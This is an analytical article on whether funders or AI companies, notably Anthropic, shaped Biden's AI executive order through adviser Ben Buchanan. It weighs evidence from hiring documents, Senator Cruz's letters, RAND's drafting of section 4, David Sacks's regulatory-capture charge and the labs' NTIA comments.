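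This doesn't establish what officials said in the meeting. Andreessen says it took place in May 2024, seven months after Biden signed the order, and his claim is about plans for a second term. Even if the order was friendly to start-ups, an official could have talked loosely about much harsher measures. The order also commissioned a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction that was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training and publication of some models, so stricter rules were at least under consideration. But abolishing start-ups would go much further, and Andreessen has offered only his own recollection.

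Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a different account when Weiss asked him about the claim. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies but had never heard such a plan, TechCrunch reported. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* also covered the exchange. Altman's account carries some weight because he attended those meetings, though OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favoured companies. David Sacks, who took over Buchanan's White House role under Trump, revived Andreessen's story in March 2026 during a dispute with Anthropic.

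### Continuity under Trump

Buchanan told CSIS in December 2024 that there would be "far more continuity" than change in AI policy. He expected Trump's officials to disagree with him about how some domestic agencies handled AI, but he thought they would share the main aims of building AI infrastructure in the United States, hiring technical talent, making systems safe and staying ahead of China. He was also "quite confident" they would want common technical standards, because companies kept telling the White House they didn't want to deal with 50 sets of rules at home and 193 around the world.

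Trump revoked the order 42 days later. Buchanan had known that Trump's platform promised repeal, and his forecast was about the substance of AI policy. In March 2025 he pointed out to Klein that the national security memorandum had survived, as had an order on AI infrastructure that Biden signed in his last days in office. Buchanan's forecast looked better in 2026, when the Trump administration began reviewing advanced models before release. This revived the idea behind the reporting rule, that the government should know what powerful models can do before the public gets them. The host of ChinaTalk remarked on the reversal, after the administration had spent two years dismissing its predecessors' safety worries as an overreaction. Axios reported that in September Altman described the review of Astra as a "productive process".

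Since the Klein interview, Buchanan has talked more about computing power and competition with China than about the order. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he had been right about hypotheses he held but couldn't prove in 2021, above all that AI would matter for national security and that computing power was central to it. That autumn he and Tantum Collins published an essay in Foreign Affairs warning that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits". They called for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the government, a far closer relationship than the order had tried to create. The magazine's podcast introduced Buchanan as the scholar who "crafted the Biden administration's AI strategy".

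## Did funders or AI companies shape the order through Buchanan?

No one has published evidence that a funder or an AI company used Ben Buchanan to shape Executive Order 14110. He had links to a donor who had invested in Anthropic, and he later advised the company. But the documents about his hiring predate the work on the order, and the reports that outsiders wrote parts of the order are about RAND, a think tank. Buchanan's own denial is too broad, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly proposed something like the order's reporting rule months before Biden signed it.

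### The links to Anthropic

The charge is that two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Buchanan, pursued policies that suited Anthropic, an AI company that shared a funder with their previous employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny was CSET's founding director, and Buchanan ran its project on AI and cybersecurity. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million, and CSET had almost no other source of funds, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and hired Buchanan. At around the same time, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's initial $124 million funding round.

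Open Philanthropy had been funding CSET for about two years before that round, so it can't have started the grants to protect Moskovitz's investment. The Examiner also cautioned that the ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Support of that kind is a more plausible form of influence here than instructions to Buchanan. By paying for a large centre on AI and security, Open Philanthropy helped determine which experts were available when the White House went looking.

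### The hiring documents

The Examiner obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and published its story in April 2026. Matheny had hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other outside organizations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

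Critics of the act mostly object that outsiders can pay the salaries of people who make policy, but because of the reimbursement, taxpayers paid Buchanan's. He still had a job to return to at Georgetown, at a centre that depended on one donor, though that tied him to the donor less than a salary would have.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His statement doesn't address whether CSET had influenced his views before he arrived.

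The Examiner's article doesn't mention Executive Order 14110. Matheny had left the White House before work on the order began, and the article gives no end date for Buchanan's loan from Georgetown. Its main example of a policy that suited Anthropic is the set of restrictions on chip exports to China, which the company urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep. The Examiner cites Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of those restrictions. But the Semafor article, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), applied the phrase to the AI diffusion rule, a later measure that also limited chip sales to Gulf states.

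Buchanan did help write the earlier restrictions of October 2022. When discussing them with ChinaTalk, he said that probably the strongest technical signal that computing power mattered was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. The paper showed mathematically how AI performance improves with more computation. Buchanan said this after he had begun advising the company, but his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay confirms that he already considered computing power important. Anthropic's future founders therefore influenced him, but through public research and before they had a company that could benefit.

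### Cruz's letters to the agencies

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about borrowed AI staff. His letter to the National Science Foundation cited "reasonable concerns" among critics that these people were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He went further himself, claiming that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" and "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda".

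Cruz asked who had carried out the order, not who had written it. In April 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. His question was fair, especially since agencies don't have to report such loans to the government's personnel office.

The letter names Moskovitz and two officials, but not Buchanan. The officials are Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute, who previously worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who previously worked at Google DeepMind. Cruz cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at three agencies, which doesn't match Buchanan's arrangement.

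Cruz also treated a donor's foundation as if it were a technology company. His letter describes the personnel programme as a way to borrow staff from nonprofits, universities and other organisations, but his Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, calls these staff "Big Tech AI employees".

### RAND and section 4

Cruz's September 2024 letter to Matheny, by then the head of RAND, is much more relevant to the drafting. Cruz wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role in drafting" the order, particularly section 4, which contains the reporting rule (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

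Cruz's main source was a December 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon. By Cruz's account, it reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before the signing, and that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of a RAND centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The White House had been developing the order since at least July, so Alstott's testimony probably came too late to be the source. RAND may have given the White House the same advice earlier, or the two may have reached similar conclusions separately.

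RAND has described its part more modestly. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson referred to initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025), a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. These accounts are closer than they seem, since a researcher who answers a request with suggested wording has supplied both expertise and a draft. Some of section 4 therefore quite likely began as text from RAND. The evidence of drafting by RAND is more specific than any produced about Buchanan.

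RAND also had closer ties to Anthropic at the time. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, with Matheny as one of its five members. Cruz exaggerated when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but he had identified a more direct link between people close to Anthropic and the text of the order than Buchanan's old job at Georgetown.

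Cruz's account of RAND's work doesn't mention Buchanan, and RAND's statement refers only to "policymakers". Buchanan would have been an obvious contact for RAND's researchers, since he was the White House's AI adviser and Matheny had once hired him, but Bruce Reed or Elizabeth Kelly could just as easily have asked for RAND's help.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In a post on 14 October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. His post was about state laws, and Trump had revoked the order nine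 months earlier. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

On 1 March 2026, Sacks endorsed Marc Andreessen's story about the Biden administration's plans for start-ups. He added, without naming anyone, that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to work at Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over", MRC Free Speech America reported.

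Kelly, whom officials credited with much of the order's domestic content, joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked with Buchanan on chips at the National Security Council, and made Buchanan an adviser.

Sacks's post is misleading, though, about Biden's AI staff in general. Pirate Wires reviewed 35 former staffers who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks. OpenAI also employed more former Biden officials than Anthropic did. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) looked at senior officials from across the government and counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

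Later in March, Sacks explained on the All-In podcast what he meant by capture. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he objected to "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". He said this would be a form of capture whatever Anthropic's motives were. The order hardly fits even this broad definition, because it required no licence and spared almost every start-up from reporting.

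### Had the labs asked for the reporting rule?

Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the AI labs "never knew that was coming" when the reporting rule appeared, and that it was "simply not true" that they had asked for it. He said he had never had "discrete individual policy lobbying" from them. According to him, they mostly warned the government to prepare for powerful AI, and the closest they came to a specific request was asking for more energy.

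Two of the leading labs had asked for something similar in writing. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) and OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) both date from June, more than four months before Biden signed the order. Anthropic also published its recommendations in a post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*.

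| Subject | Anthropic's comment | OpenAI's comment | The order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Developers must register them confidentially with their government before training | Disclosure and registration could be appropriate | Developers must report current and planned training |
| Safety tests | Companies must disclose some of their methods and results | Risk assessments before release could be a condition of a licence | Developers must report red-team results |
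| Testing by outsiders | Compulsory before the release of advanced models | May become more valuable, with open questions about who should do it | No requirement |
| Permission | No release of a model above a risk threshold without sufficient safeguards | Licences for developers of the most capable future models | No requirement |

OpenAI also called the scale of computing resources a "promising basis" for deciding which companies should face extra obligations. The order's thresholds use the same basis.

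Buchanan could still be right that the rule surprised the labs. Neither comment mentions the Defense Production Act, and a lab can propose a policy without knowing that the White House is about to adopt it. He may also be right that nobody lobbied him personally. But his wider claim that the labs hadn't asked for the rule is wrong, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both suggested reporting to the department that the order later put in charge of it.

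This overlap is poor evidence of capture. The government had invited the comments, and the companies made them in public. The White House adopted the part about information but left out the licences OpenAI had proposed, which would have done far more to keep competitors out.

### Buchanan's work for Anthropic

Klein said on 4 March 2025 that Buchanan was "not a guy working for an AI lab". By 30 May, Albergotti had reported that Buchanan was an adviser to Anthropic and had been working for it "on safety and other issues". The Daily Beast also described him as an adviser. Neither gave a start date. If Klein's description was accurate, Buchanan started between 4 March and 30 May, at most about four months after leaving the White House.

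A job that starts in 2025 doesn't by itself show why an official supported a policy in 2023. The official may have favoured the company because he hoped to work there, or the company may have hired him because he already agreed with it. Distinguishing the two would require evidence from the time, such as talks about a job or a change of position that helped the company, and Buchanan's critics haven't produced any. His views on computing power predate Anthropic and seem to have changed little afterwards. Albergotti's source said Buchanan opposed Trump's deal to send advanced chips to Gulf states, as one would expect from an architect of the diffusion rule.

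Buchanan's advisory work for Anthropic does matter for judging what he has said since he took it on. He apparently had no tie to the company when he made his denial to Klein, but he gave his statement to the Washington Examiner more than ten months after Semafor reported one. The Examiner quoted from that Semafor article but left out the advisory work, the most direct link between Buchanan and Anthropic.
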